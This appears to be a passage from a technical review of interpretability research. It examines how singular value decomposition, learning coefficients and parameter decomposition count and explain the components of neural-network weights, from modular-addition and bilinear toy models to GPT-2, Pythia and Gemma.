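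Lakkapragada also measured the learning coefficient of autoencoders, which compress their input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The inputs had 100 entries but varied in only $r$ directions, and the network compressed them to $r$ numbers. The learning coefficient rose linearly with $r$ ($R^2 = 0.998$), which Lakkapragada found surprising for a nonlinear network. A linear autoencoder would also give a straight line, because it has to send $r$ input directions to the right places in a 100-dimensional space, which fixes $100r$ numbers. However, the networks also had more weights as $r$ grew ($25{,}600 + 256r$), so the line could reflect the size of the network as well as the data.

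The estimates were less accurate for polynomials, where the right answer is half the number of coefficients. They were too low, and lower still when the inputs covered a narrower interval. The finite scale of the measurement is a better explanation than the one Lakkapragada suggests, that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited interval. Two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, but for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, $x^{50}$ is always below $10^{-15}$, so its coefficient can change enormously without a detectable effect on the loss.

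### The rank of modular addition

Modular addition is a harder test because the network is nonlinear and nobody chose its algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, then worked out how it did so. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, and the attention and MLP layers combine them into the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$. The output then scores every candidate answer $c$ by

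$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct.

Each product on the right corresponds to one rank-one component of the matrix from neurons to outputs. The component computes a single number from the neurons and multiplies it by a wave over the 113 candidates. Each frequency needs two components because an angle and its negative have the same cosine, so a cosine alone would give identical scores to the sums 5 and 108, which is −5 modulo 113.

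One frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but the best wrong answer would score 99.8% as much. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are equally strong, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Five frequencies should give a matrix of rank 10, and the measured matrix is close to that. When Nanda and colleagues approximated it by the ten waves, the error was under 0.55% of its Frobenius norm, so the singular values after the tenth account for at most about 0.003% of the sum of the squared singular values. A rank-10 matrix of this size, 113×512, has $10 \times (113 + 512 - 10) = 6{,}150$ free parameters. The network stores the matrix as the product of two others, which together contain 80,000 numbers.

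Removing components also supports the cut-off. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neurons' activity that lies along these ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only that part, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. The weak components were not needed here, unlike those in Pythia's MLP matrices.

The spectrum thus gives the right number of components for this trained network, though a network with a single frequency could in principle do the task with two.

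### The learning coefficient of modular addition

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) measured the learning coefficient in small MLPs trained to add modulo a prime $p$. It grew linearly with $p$ in networks that had learned to add, but roughly with $p^2$ in networks that memorised a random table instead, as did the number of entries to memorise.

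At the largest prime, different runs learned between four and seven frequencies, which would give ranks from 8 to 14 at two components per frequency. Yet the runs' estimated coefficients were within about 10% of one another, at about twice the theoretical value for a single frequency. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the sampling may have explored solutions that rely on two frequencies, however many the network had learned. If so, redundant frequencies add to the count from the singular values but not to the coefficient.

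Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, obtained a different result for width. Their networks have $K$ hidden neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. A neuron has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights, and one of these $3p$ numbers is redundant because rescaling the incoming weights can be undone in the outgoing ones. For a typical solution, they derive

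$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p - 1).$$

The measured coefficient did rise linearly with both $p$ and $K$, although networks of every width learned to add. Panickssery and Vaintrob had found that it grew less than proportionally with network size. The two studies used different activation functions and sampling settings. Cullen and colleagues warn that the absolute values depend on the sampling, so they rely only on how the estimates scale.

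The formula probably overestimates the count for some of these networks. With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, it gives 161,792 effective parameters out of 162,816 stored. But there are only $53^2$ possible inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 output values, and near an ordinary minimum the data can't determine more quantities than that. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula, though, as a reference value that trained networks may fall below.

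During training, the coefficient rose to a peak while the network was memorising, then fell as it began to predict new sums correctly. This agrees with the idea that the general rule takes fewer effective parameters than memorising. But the formulas of Cullen and colleagues do not predict the fall. They give at most $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$ for memorising, about a third of the value for the general rule, because they assume the first layer is fixed while the network memorises.

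### Why low rank did not reveal the algorithm

A ten-component approximation captures nearly all of the neuron-to-output matrix, but it doesn't show that the components are waves. Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, which writes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An SVD only finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by strength. If two waves $x$ and $y$ with different frequencies are equally strong, the mixtures $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$ are equally valid singular vectors. If their strengths are nearly equal, a small disturbance is enough to mix them.

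Modular multiplication is an even clearer case. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, $2 = 2^1$ and $4 = 2^2$, so their product is $2^3 = 8$, which equals 3 modulo 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed a transformer trained on such products. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's Fourier transform is spread evenly over the frequencies. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, it has four sharp peaks, and 496 of the 512 neurons have over 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Reordering a matrix's rows does not change its singular values, so they are the same whether or not the Fourier pattern is visible.

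The components also leave out how the neurons produce the waves. In the addition network, 44 neurons work mainly with frequency 14, and the matrix combines them into two components. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that each neuron's output wave is shifted almost exactly twice as much as its input wave. A researcher has to look at individual neurons to find this rule.

Low rank is common in networks that learn this task. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found it in networks that read their inputs one at a time, again with each part tied to particular frequencies. Researchers still disagree about whether such networks all use the same algorithm, which can't be determined from the rank alone. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*,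 argue that the networks share an abstract algorithm, although earlier work had taken differences between their neurons as evidence of separate algorithms.

### Bilinear layers

In a bilinear layer, the weights determine the function in a way that one can write out exactly. The layer applies two matrices $W$ and $V$ to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. It is a gated MLP without the gate's nonlinear function. Any chosen output, such as the score for the digit 5, is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

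$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Here $Q$ is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, the $v_i$ are its perpendicular eigenvectors and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues (not learning coefficients). The singular values of $Q$ are the absolute values of the $\lambda_i$. For example, the product of two inputs can be written as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

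so it has one positive and one negative component of equal strength. Multiplying a row of $W$ by 10 and dividing the same row of $V$ by 10 changes the spectra of both matrices but leaves $Q$ as it was. The spectrum of $Q$ therefore avoids one of the rescaling problems that affect ordinary weight matrices.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained such a layer to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit had its own $Q$ with 300 eigenvectors. Keeping only the ten eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A symmetric 300×300 matrix of rank 10 has 2,955 free parameters, so all ten digits need at most 29,550, compared with the 180,000 stored in the layer's two matrices.

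In a follow-up, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) found that networks with widths from 30 to 1,000 lost similar amounts of accuracy when cut to the same number of eigenvectors. The number of eigenvectors needed therefore depended little on the network's width.

They also tested a task with a known answer. A network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. A single squared component can do this, because the square is large for both a strong match and a strong mismatch. The decomposition had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, and the next largest was −0.04. The leading eigenvector looked like the target picture and was sufficient for the task. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit chance features of the training images and disappeared under stronger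 regularisation.

Regularisation also changed the count on ordinary digits. Weight decay pushed many small eigenvalues to zero and hardly changed the leading eigenvectors. Adding random noise to the inputs made the eigenvectors look more like strokes of a digit and less like scattered pixels at the edge of the image. The main text of the 2025 paper describes noise as lowering the rank of the spectrum, but in the measurements in its appendix, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors. In the 2024 experiments, a network with both weight decay and noise between its layers was as accurate as one with neither, so equally accurate networks can have different numbers of components.

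### Why language models may differ

Most of these tasks need only a few strong components, and either the design or weight decay removed most of what the network didn't need. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not learn the general rule without some form of regularisation. Under these conditions the spectrum has a gap, and the choice of effective rank measure matters little. Predicting text, by contrast, involves a huge number of facts and patterns, from very common to very rare, and there is no reason to expect a gap between those a model uses and those it doesn't.

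The researchers also knew what to look for. They could run the addition network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and compare its parts with trigonometric formulas. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

Bilinear layers can be used in language models, but most current models have a nonlinear gate. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the gate from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, as they continued training. After 400 million tokens the loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that kept the gate. The exact decomposition still covers only one layer at a time. Tracing every eigenvector back through the layers produces a number of terms that grows exponentially with depth.

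A deep model also has no obvious outputs, like the ten digits, for which to compute $Q$. Pearce and colleagues took their outputs from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe a layer's activity using a few directions at a time. One direction became active after words such as "not" and made positive words more likely. Its two dominant eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, close to the pattern for a product, and the direction did respond to a negation combined with a negative sentiment.

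In language models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors reproduced most such outputs with correlations above 0.75 when the output was active. But these figures depended on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed and the language model's weights stayed the same. The number of components a layer appears to need can therefore depend on which outputs a researcher chooses to explain.

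## Whether singular vectors show what a network has learned

Researchers knew to look for waves in the addition network. They have no such guide for a language model's components, so they must work out what a component does to find out whether it holds something learned. One quick method is to translate the component's singular vectors into words. The resulting lists are often clear, but a list's clarity doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the component for the task at hand.

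### Reading a singular vector as a list of words

A transformer's last step multiplies the token's vector by the output vocabulary matrix, which has one row per token (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The result is a score for each possible next token. Since every layer reads from and adds to a vector of the same length, one can multiply a singular vector of that length by the same matrix:

1. Choose a matrix that reads from or writes to the token's vector, and compute its SVD.
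2. Take the singular vector that has the length of the token's vector. For an MLP's down-projection this is the output direction, and for the up-projection it is the input direction. For a head's value–output product, both directions qualify.
3. Multiply it by the vocabulary matrix to get a score for every token.
4. List the highest-scoring tokens and look for a theme.

Suppose token vectors have two entries, and the vocabulary rows are (0.9, 0.1) for "fire", (0.8, 0.2) for "flame", (−0.9, 0.1) for "ice" and (0, 1) for "the". An output direction of (1, 0) gives these words scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and 0, so ranking them by score puts "fire" and "flame" first and "ice" last.

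For an output direction, the scores have a definite meaning. If $e_t$ is the vocabulary row for token $t$, a component adds

$$\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot e_t)$$

to that token's score when its input is $x$. This ignores the final normalisation and anything later layers do with the output. The last factor is fixed by the weights, and only the middle one depends on the text. For an input direction, the word list is a guess about what the component responds to, and it assumes that the layer represents words in the same way as the model's output does.

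The two interpretability researchers who plotted the spectrum of a GPT-2 head in 2022 tried this method on the GPT-2 models. In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium, separate components gave lists of words about writing, recording, newspapers and social media. Matrices of random numbers gave lists with no theme, so the vocabulary matrix alone does not produce the themes. The method never worked on the query–key products. The researchers suspected that these products often deal with grammar and word order, which word lists would not reveal.

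*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applied the SVD to the value–output products of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and interpreted the singular vectors without running any data through the model.

### Labelling by hand and by machine

To measure how often the method works, the two researchers labelled the 40 strongest directions in each of the 24 up-projections in GPT-2 medium, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme, and rejected it if the list mixed several. They then had GPT-3 label the 30 strongest directions of the MLP matrices in three GPT-2 models, with a second prompt to check each answer.

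| | Labels by hand | Labels by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Matrices | Up-projections | Up- and down-projections |
| Effect of depth | Readable share rises almost steadily | Rises from about 40–50% to 80–90%, with much noise |
| Effect of rank | Strongest component unreadable, the next ones clearest, then a decline | No clear change |

The researchers estimated that about 70–80% of the 50 strongest components in the later layers of GPT-2 medium were readable. Most components in the first few layers were unreadable, as were most MLP components beyond about the hundredth. In attention heads, readability often began to decline around the thirtieth component.

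The strongest component was usually just a list of the most common or rarest tokens. Brown had worked on a similar method for image classifiers, described in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), and reported that the strongest component was harder to interpret there too. In VGG-16 it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes share.

The researchers called the disagreement about rank a major inconsistency. Their prompts may explain part of it. One worked example taught GPT-3 to describe a list of very common words, such as "the" and "of", as prepositions. GPT-3 would therefore tend to accept the strongest components, which the human labellers had rejected for containing only common words. An example in the checking prompt approved the verdict that "balloon", "flying" and "Wings" have no shared meaning. The researchers also found some of their own labels debatable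 and sometimes preferred GPT-3's. The percentages are therefore rough, but both methods found more readable components in later layers.

### Deleting a direction

A readable list of words is more convincing if deleting the component changes the probabilities the model gives those words. In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium, the researchers found a component for fire and another for ice. They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested "fire" and deleted one component at a time. Deleting the fire component reduced the probability of "fire" much more than deleting the others did, while deleting the ice component raised it.

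These single deletions rarely changed the model's overall behavior. The researchers thought this was because many layers do similar work at the same time. The experiment supports the labels given to a few components, but it can't show how much the model depends on those components.

### Ties, signs and word counts

One objection is that an SVD can return mixtures of components that are equally strong, as it could with the waves in modular addition. For example,

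$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sums consist of two perpendicular components of strength 2. If the first coordinate stands for dogs and the second for law, the first sum gives one list for each theme. The second gives one list that mixes the themes and another with dogs at the top and law at the bottom. The matrix determines only the plane that the two directions span. Nearly equal singular values cause the same problem, because a tiny change to the matrix can then rotate the singular vectors by a large angle.

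The researchers replied that the singular values of their GPT-2 head were reasonably well spaced. If the values fall by a constant percentage from about 10 to 0.6 over 64 components, each is about 4% smaller than the one before. The gaps between neighboring values would then shrink from about 0.4 at the top to 0.03 at the bottom, so the strong components are fairly stable and the weak ones less so.

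MLP matrices have many more singular values, and most of them are close together. In a random 4,096×1,024 matrix whose entries have standard deviation 0.02, the average gap between neighbouring singular values is about 0.00125. Randomly changing each weight by about that much, or 6% of the standard deviation, is enough to mix neighbouring components thoroughly. Closely spaced singular values can therefore explain why some components are unreadable, but they are unlikely to produce the clear lists, because mixing two themes normally makes a list less clear.

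The signs are arbitrary too. Reversing both the input and output directions of a component leaves the matrix unchanged, because $(-u)(-v)^\top = uv^\top$. The top and bottom of a word list can therefore swap places between two computations of the same SVD. The component's effect is still well defined. In the example with "fire" and "ice", an input with a positive amount of $v$ raises the score of "fire", and an input with a negative amount raises that of "ice". Interpreting a component therefore requires reading both ends of the list and checking on real text which sign occurs.

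A different objection is that applying the SVD to word counts also produces word clusters, without any neural network. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, uses a table of how often each word occurs in each document, usually weighted to reduce the influence of common words. The table's singular vectors often have recognisable themes, particularly after a further rotation. A themed list may therefore show only that the weights reflect which words tend to occur together.

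This is a reasonable description of some of GPT-2's early components, whose lists looked like words typical of sports or news articles. Such components can still be useful, since these associations help to predict text. But the list alone can't show whether the model uses a component to process a concept or the component merely points towards a group of related words. Distinguishing the two requires experiments on the model's behaviour.

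### Several functions in one attention head

Ahmad and colleagues tested which components GPT-2 small needs for three tasks. They gave each component a mask between 0 and 1. A component works normally when its mask is 1, but when its mask is 0 it receives activity from an altered prompt with a different correct answer, except in query–key products, where it is removed. They kept the weights fixed and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions with as few active components as possible.

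| Task | Components kept | Predictions matching the full model | Accuracy, masked and full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 8.7% | 77% | 70% and 79% |
| Choose "he" or "she" for a named person | 3.2% | 86% | 75% and 77% |
| Complete a later year | 4.8% | 33% | not reported |

The low match on years is hard to interpret because many years are correct answers. In general, the selected components preserved the model's predictions much better than an equal number chosen for their large singular values.

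Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), which earlier work had described as copying names. They computed how much each component of its query–key product contributed to the attention scores of real words. The strongest component picked out the first token of the text. The seventh gave names an average score of +3.5 and action words such as "went" −4.4. The twenty-eighth gave higher scores to names, especially at their first mention, and had the highest mask of the three, 0.97.

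The evidence for these functions varies. The seventh component clearly separates names from actions. The twenty-eighth also gives "and" a score of about 3 to 4, higher than some repeated names, so "detects names" describes it only loosely. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a component in another head favours the correct name of two, but it did so in only 54–59% of cases, where chance is 50%.

A component's top words can be misleading. The strongest value–output component of head 11.7 has the top words "herself", "Her" and "hers", and its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of any other pronoun component listed. But its average activation was 0.755 in prompts about men and 0.774 in prompts about women. It pushed towards feminine words about equally in both, so it could not help the model choose a pronoun, and its mask was almost zero.

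For components that did respond to gender, they replaced each activation with its average from prompts about the opposite gender. They repeated this with the components' singular values enlarged.

| Strength of the components | "He" changed to "she" | "She" changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

The reversal that Ahmad and colleagues describe as perfect is perfect in both directions only when they enlarge the components. Almost any vector that pushes from "she" towards "he" would change the answer if it were large enough. The results at actual strength are more informative: the selected components account for most choices of "he", but the model must have other ways to arrive at "she". The swap changed only the vector from which the model computes its final scores, so it measures the components' direct effect and not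 any effect they have through later layers.

### Detectors and effectors in MLPs

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, extend this approach to the MLPs of the GPT-2 family. They treat each component of an MLP matrix as a pair of singular vectors, a detector that responds to a pattern in the input and an effector that determines what the component outputs. They measure how much each pair contributes directly to the model's prediction.

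This measurement addresses a weakness of the 2022 method, because a component with a clear word list but no contribution would score low. This method also needs no extra training and finds the dominant pairs orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network to describe the first. But its speed doesn't show that the pairs are the right units, and measuring direct contributions again leaves out effects through later layers.

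The nonlinear function between an MLP's two projections also prevents an output direction of the first matrix from feeding directly into an input direction of the second. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) constructs a linear map that reproduces the model's predicted output vector for one given text, then translates the map's singular vectors into tokens. The map covers the whole model, including its nonlinear functions, but holds only for that text. Its components describe how the model made one prediction and can't be used to count what is stored in the weights.

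### When singular vectors match features

All these studies assume that a singular vector lines up with a feature, a direction that represents some property of the text. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when this should happen in an attention head's query–key product.

In their simplest case, a head should attend to a token if feature $x_1$ is present in the query token and feature $y_1$ in the other one. Training then produces a matrix of rank one. Its singular vector on the query side is proportional to

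$$\left(x_1x_1^\top + x_2x_2^\top + \dots + x_Nx_N^\top\right)^{-1} x_1,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are all the features that can occur in the query token. If they are spread evenly over all directions, the matrix in brackets is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along $x_1$.

When features are not orthogonal, the singular vectors can differ from them. Suppose there are only two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives a singular vector along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is 37 degrees away from $x_1$ and perpendicular to $x_2$. The head has learned a direction that detects $x_1$ while ignoring $x_2$. Reading this vector as the feature $x_1$ would give a distorted picture of what the model represents.

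The theorem partly assumes its conclusion, because in the precise version the target attention pattern comes from a matrix that already has these singular vectors, and the proof shows that training recovers it. The experiments are more independent, because the features and the head's weights develop together. Franco and colleagues trained a small model to store 100 features in 50 dimensions and made 20 pairs of them matter to its attention head. All 40 of these features lined up with singular vectors and became perpendicular to the other features. The most important pairs aligned first. However, each pair had a different importance, so the experiment did not test exact ties.

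Features in real models are not spread evenly. Franco and colleagues estimated this unevenness in GPT-2 and imposed similar amounts on a small model with fixed features. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even when the unevenness was near the top of the range. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, although they describe the alignment as good.

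They could not check the alignment directly in real language models, where nobody knows the true features, so they tested a consequence of it. The score that a head computes for a query token $r$ and another token $s$ is a sum over components:

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(r \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot s).$$

If the singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the sum. Franco and Crovella's *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found such sparse sums in GPT-2 and used them to trace how the model's attention heads influence one another when it has to name a recipient.

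The new study followed the same task through the training of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. It measured the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the others. At the start, many components contributed to this difference. By the end, typically one to four were enough to reach its full value. That count can be too low, because positive and negative contributions may cancel. If the contributions are 5, 4, 3, −4 and −3, the total is 5 and the first reaches it alone, although the others are nearly as large. The sums also became sparser by a second measure, which uses the absolute sizes of the contributions.

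As a control, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, and the sparsity disappeared. This is a stricter test than comparing a trained matrix with random numbers, since it shows that the particular directions matter and not just the shape of the spectrum. The largest terms often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. Not every head had a sparse sum, though, and a sparse sum does not show that people can interpret its components. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with directions shared by many features rather than with single features.

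### Dividing the matrix into tiles

Manvi and Tajreen (August 2026) questioned whether one should decompose the whole matrix in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*. They divided the input columns of each matrix in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, into "tiles", usually 512 columns wide, and took the two strongest components of each tile. They measured what share of the squared length of the layer's output lay along each component's output direction, averaged this over tokens and components, and subtracted the result for random directions.

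| Matrix | Tiled SVD | Whole-matrix SVD | Highest possible for whole-matrix SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 18 | 0.383 | 0.102 | 0.125 |
| Down-projection, layer 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Down-projection, layer 25 (the last) | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly, but their measure puts it at a disadvantage. The output directions of a whole-matrix SVD are perpendicular, so their shares add up to at most 1. With the usual tile width, the comparison uses eight components for the attention-output matrix and 36 for the down-projection, so the average share is at most 1/8 for the first and 1/36 for the second. The last column lists these limits.

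Components from different tiles can point in the same direction, so adding their shares can count the same output more than once. In the first row, the eight tiled shares add up to about 3, so the directions must overlap heavily. The eight whole-matrix components account for about 82% of the squared output. The study therefore shows that the components depend on how one divides the matrix, but it does not show that tiles are better.

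Its other main experiment is a useful test of reading vectors through the vocabulary. Manvi and Tajreen added a component's output direction to the model's activity, measured the change in each possible next token's score, and compared the ranking of these changes with the ranking from the vocabulary matrix. For the down-projection, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18–24, and 0.91 in the last layer. For the attention-output matrix, it reached 0.75 in the last layer.

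A word list therefore predicts a component's effect well at the end of the network, but it is almost useless for MLPs near the start, because later layers transform their output before it reaches the end of the network. The early components of GPT-2 may be unreadable because the vocabulary is the wrong set of terms for describing them.

Manvi and Tajreen also report that all 182 matrices passed their tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they searched for settings under which the matrices passed, and a correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the comparison with the vocabulary. They don't claim that the components have meanings people would recognise.

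### The components that nobody can read

The two researchers who labelled GPT-2's components suggested two reasons why the weaker ones made no sense. The model might not be using them, or it might be using them for obscure patterns in the text that people fail to recognise. Only the first explanation would justify leaving these components out of a parameter count.

Two later studies of Pythia models count against unused space as a general explanation, because weak components mattered in both the MLPs and the attention heads. Neither study tested whether those components were readable, so an unreadable component in GPT-2 could still be unused. One reader proposed testing this directly by deleting all the unreadable components and, separately, all the readable ones. The researchers had not tried this and expected so many deletions to just scramble the model.

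A component can also be unreadable because of the method. Its list may be meaningless because the component is in an early layer, or because its singular value is so close to its neighbours' that the SVD has mixed their directions. Even when the singular values are well separated, an SVD returns no more directions than the rank of the matrix, and all of them are perpendicular. If a layer represents more features than that, some of them can't have their own singular vector.

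## Whether a network's parts can outnumber its singular values

The SVD splits an $m \times n$ matrix into at most $\min(m, n)$ components, which is too few to match each feature to its own component if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A network can represent these extra features along directions that are not perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition, though this causes some interference between them. One small language model discussed below represents each of its 50,277 tokens with 768 numbers, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular.

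### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has to compress three features into two numbers. It can place them at 120 degrees to one another, with one column for each feature:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

A second layer multiplies the result by $W^\top$ and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the input $(1, 0, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0)$ and then $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$, and the ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which recovers the input exactly. If two features are present, each comes back at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. So the arrangement works only when features rarely occur together.

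The SVD of this matrix does not recover the features. Since $WW^\top$ is 1.5 times the identity, both singular values are $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the output directions. At most one of them can point along a feature, and only by chance. Even if the SVD returns $(1, 0)$, the matching input direction is $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$, which combines all three features. Making the features unequal in strength would usually make the singular values differ, but the two output directions would still be perpendicular.

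The features do correspond to a sum of three components:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & 0 & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting the last of these removes the third feature and leaves the other two intact. If we instead delete the singular component along $(0, 1)$, the second and third features both have the code $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the network can no longer tell them apart.

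None of this gives the matrix extra parameters. It has six entries, and the formula $r(m+n-r)$ correctly counts six independent numbers. But we can't take the rank as the number of things the layer represents.

### Splitting weights by what each input needs

We can write this $W$ as a sum of three rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. The split by columns stands out only because an input with one feature needs just one component. Parameter decomposition uses this property as a training objective.

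Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced an attribution-based version. They divide a network's weights into components, each with the same shape as the whole network, and train the components to meet three demands. Their sum must reproduce the original weights. On any one input, the few components with the largest estimated contributions must reproduce the output by themselves. Each component must also be simple, which the method enforces with a penalty on the singular values $\lambda_i$ of the component's own matrices:

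$$\sum_i \lambda_i^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

With $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the penalty favours low rank. It is 2 for two singular values of 1, but about 1.19 for a single singular value of $\sqrt{2}$, which has the same sum of squares.

The method recovered five features from a 2×5 matrix. Braun and colleagues point out that an SVD of this matrix could have found at most two components. The average cosine between the recovered and true directions was 0.998, but the components were about 11% too short, and the method needed a special adjustment to work in this case. In another toy network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, though some components also helped compute a second one.

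The method was also hard to scale, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. It estimates contributions from gradients, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) criticises these estimates as often inaccurate. That paper's method deletes components at random, wholly or in part, and checks whether the output changes. It saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces.

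### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random deletions can miss the rare combinations that do the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that searches for them. The work comes mainly from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It writes each matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} a_c b_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $C$ may exceed the number of rows and columns, the directions need not be perpendicular, and $\Delta$ is whatever the components leave out. A separate network assigns each component an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies each component by a mask,

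$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A component with importance 1 always stays, while one with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay the same whatever values the masks take. $\Delta$ always has importance 0.

A useless decomposition could meet the easier requirement that the model still works when all the unimportant components are removed together. For example, it could have a separate component for each training example that produces the right output by itself and is called important only on that example. Switching some of the other components back on reveals the problem, because their outputs spoil the result.

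Let $D(r)$ be the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original ones. Over $N$ tokens $t$, the method minimises

$$\beta_1 \max_r D(r) + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}_r D(r) + \beta_3 M + \beta_4 F + \beta_5 \|\Delta\|^2,$$

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_c(t)^p, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_c(t)^p \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{t'} g_c(t')^p\Big).$$

The adversary approximates the maximum by gradient ascent, and random draws approximate the average. $M$ keeps the number of important components per token small. $F$ discourages components that serve several functions. If one component is fully important on 100 tokens, it adds $100 \log_2 101 \approx 666$ to the sum in $F$. Two components that are each fully important on a different half of those tokens add a total of $100 \log_2 51 \approx 567$, while $M$ is the same in both cases. The last term, averaged over the entries of the matrices,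 keeps $\Delta$ small.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices and left out the token embeddings. The smaller dimension of each matrix is 768, so their SVDs give at most 18,432 components in total. The table compares this maximum with the number of components in use, meaning those with an average importance above one in a million.

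| Layer | Most singular values possible | Components in use | Important at an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,608 | 3,709 | 45 |
| 1 | 4,608 | 848 | 19 |
| 2 | 4,608 | 1,943 | 50 |
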